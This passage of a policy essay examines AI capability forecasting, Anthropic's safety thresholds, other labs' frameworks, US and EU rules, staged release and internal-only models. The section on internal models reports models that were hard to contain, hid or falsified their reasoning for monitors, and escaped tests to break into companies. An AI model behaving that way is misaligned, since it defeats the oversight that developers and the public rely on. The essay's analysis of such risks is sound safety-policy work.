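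Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but a company under pressure from a careless rival has the most reason not to pause. Without a firm promise to pause, the company would need a margin closer to 14 than to 6, but its new policy sets no numerical margin.

### A threshold met by expectation

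In November 2026 Anthropic used a forecast to decide that it had crossed one of its own thresholds, which concerns AI research done by AI. Companies meet this threshold if their models could replace all their research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also meet it if they "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due mostly to automation, in a way that makes even greater acceleration seem likely.

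*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through three versions of Anthropic's IPO filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

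Expectations matter because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Under a rule that counted only observations, staff would have had to argue over whether 1.97 was close enough to 2. A company can act while the measurements are still disputed if its rule also counts expectations.

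The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it had METR leave forecasts for future models out of the public assessment. A company could misuse such a rule by choosing whichever forecast suited it, though Anthropic chose the less convenient one, nine days before its shares began trading.

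The decision triggers fairly modest measures. Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this threshold to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding ways round its own safeguards. More demanding measures, including protecting the weights against the strongest states, appear in the policy as recommendations for the whole industry. It's unclear whether the promises to delay now apply, because they depend on a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

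EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap included a new framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027. Under Premise 5, a warning should lead to action, but the response to this one has so far been mainly plans.

### Other companies' frameworks

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. It doesn't set a numerical buffer. Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept the option of relaxing its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

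Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, was closer to Anthropic's original rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Its 2025 framework relies on "early warning" tests, with an alert threshold meant to flag a dangerous ability before the next round of testing. DeepMind says that it may test more often or lower the threshold if faster progress makes its buffer too small. This adjustment is consistent with the calculation above, but it depends on staff noticing the faster progress in time.

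### What the law requires

European rules call for forecasts most directly. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They also choose points during development at which they will run lighter tests. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but when they apply them they must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for later improvements in the model. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable.

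California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. They must review the risks before extensive internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and normally send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. The law doesn't require forecasts or set a test that a model must pass. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

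A company could therefore obey both American laws without forecasting anything, as long as it described its methods and followed them. The European code at least requires a company to write down a date. Regulators can compare that date with what happens, and over several years they could learn which companies' forecasts are reliable.

The White House has relied on agreements with companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Auditors could check whether a company acted on its own warnings, which no outsider can reliably do now, but the accord does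 not set the size of safety margins.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who is unsure about a model can release it to a few users first. The 2023 policy already allowed this when the company could not separate a model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones. In the policy's example, the company could give a small group of vetted scientists access to biological knowledge that might help cancer researchers.

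Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, to selected partners who could use its hacking ability to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The company had foreseen the need in its May 2025 policy, which listed cyber operations as an ability to watch and mentioned phased deployment as a possible response. But the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model. No threshold in the policy covered the ability that led to the restriction, so Anthropic restricted the model by a separate decision. This supports premise 5, since the company acted without a rule that forced it to, but it is also evidence against relying on lists of thresholds written in advance.

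A restricted release gives defenders a head start, which lasts until other models catch up. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead in developing attacks. On that estimate, other leading models would have reached the same level around November if progress followed the trend, or in half the time if progress was twice as fast. A forecast of roughly when attackers will have similar tools helps partners decide which repairs to make first.

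Staging also limits the damage from failures that nobody foresaw. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and that the company needs two weeks to correct it after the first case. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Sessions per week | Time to the first case | Further cases before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | 20,000 | about 5 weeks | 0.4 |
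| Full release | 10 million | under 2 hours | 200 |

The partners take longer to find the fault but suffer far fewer failures. But if the company ended the restricted stage after two weeks, it would have only about a one in three chance of seeing the fault. Partners also use the model differently from the public. Security teams who repair their own software will rarely try to misuse the model, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would resist criminals.

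Staged release does not help with an irreversible failure, because a single case among the partners with early access would be enough to cause permanent harm. Companies also usually use a model internally before releasing it to outsiders in stages, so their own staff are in effect the first stage.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026) that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One proposal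 under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's point is sound, and METR had already argued that a model can endanger the public before its release. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it through a public service. But Anthropic says in its own policy that sabotage by an AI is most plausible in the near term at major AI companies, because a model there could influence how the company trains and tests its successors. Outsiders would also learn less about the model, because fewer of them could examine it.

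Internal use can come with weaker safeguards than public use. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily been through much safety testing and that companies often have not switched on internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models lacked the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three companies. Testers have a reason to leave safeguards off, since safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. But a model may then face its first dangerous situation with fewer safeguards than it will have later.

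A developer who wants to use a forecast to prevent this has to act before or during training, as premise 5 requires. For example, Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. The company did not say how long the delay was or what prompted it.

### Whether forecasts encourage racing

Forecasts might also increase the danger, because investors are more willing to pay for a huge training run if scaling laws show what it will probably achieve. Ganguli and colleagues made part of this argument in 2022, when they wrote that the general predictability of large models drives their rapid development, while their unpredictable features make the consequences hard to foresee. On this view, forecasts have so far helped attract investment without being good enough to prevent harm.

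Knowledge about rivals can have a similar effect. Suppose a company needs six months to build safeguards. If it knows that its nearest rival is only two months behind, it may skip safeguards that it might have built if it had been unsure. But good information can also make a company more careful. If the company knows that the rival is eight months behind, it can finish the safeguards and stay ahead. Anthropic promises to delay if there is clear evidence that it has a lead, so a real lead that nobody can demonstrate does not trigger the promise.

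Companies may also test less if they trust their forecasts. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, that forecasts identify 75% of the dangerous ones and that tests identify 90%. Forecasts alone would miss 50 dangerous models and tests alone would miss 20. Together they would miss 5 if their errors were independent. Adding forecasts to tests would therefore cut the number of missed models by three quarters, but replacing tests with forecasts would make it two and a half times as large.

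The usual reply is that having no warning is worse. A company that discovers a dangerous ability only by testing a finished model already has weights that someone could steal, and its staff may already be using the model. If safeguards take six months to build, a company warned four months ahead has to manage without them for two months, while a company with no warning has to manage without them for six months or stop.

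Forecasts would also be hard to give up. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and how much data to buy, and they would keep doing so even if nobody used forecasts for safety. The incentive to race would remain, but safety teams and regulators would have less time to prepare. This seems to me the better argument, but it supports sharing forecasts and tying them to safeguards more than improving them for their own sake. Nobody can measure the overall effect of forecasts, because there is no comparable AI industry without them.

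Competition has weakened the response to warnings, since Anthropic gave it as the main reason for no longer promising to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that developers need to slow down and proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A legal limit would also bind a company's domestic rivals, so the company would lose less by obeying a warning. It would not bind foreign rivals, which is why Amodei also calls for coordination with China.
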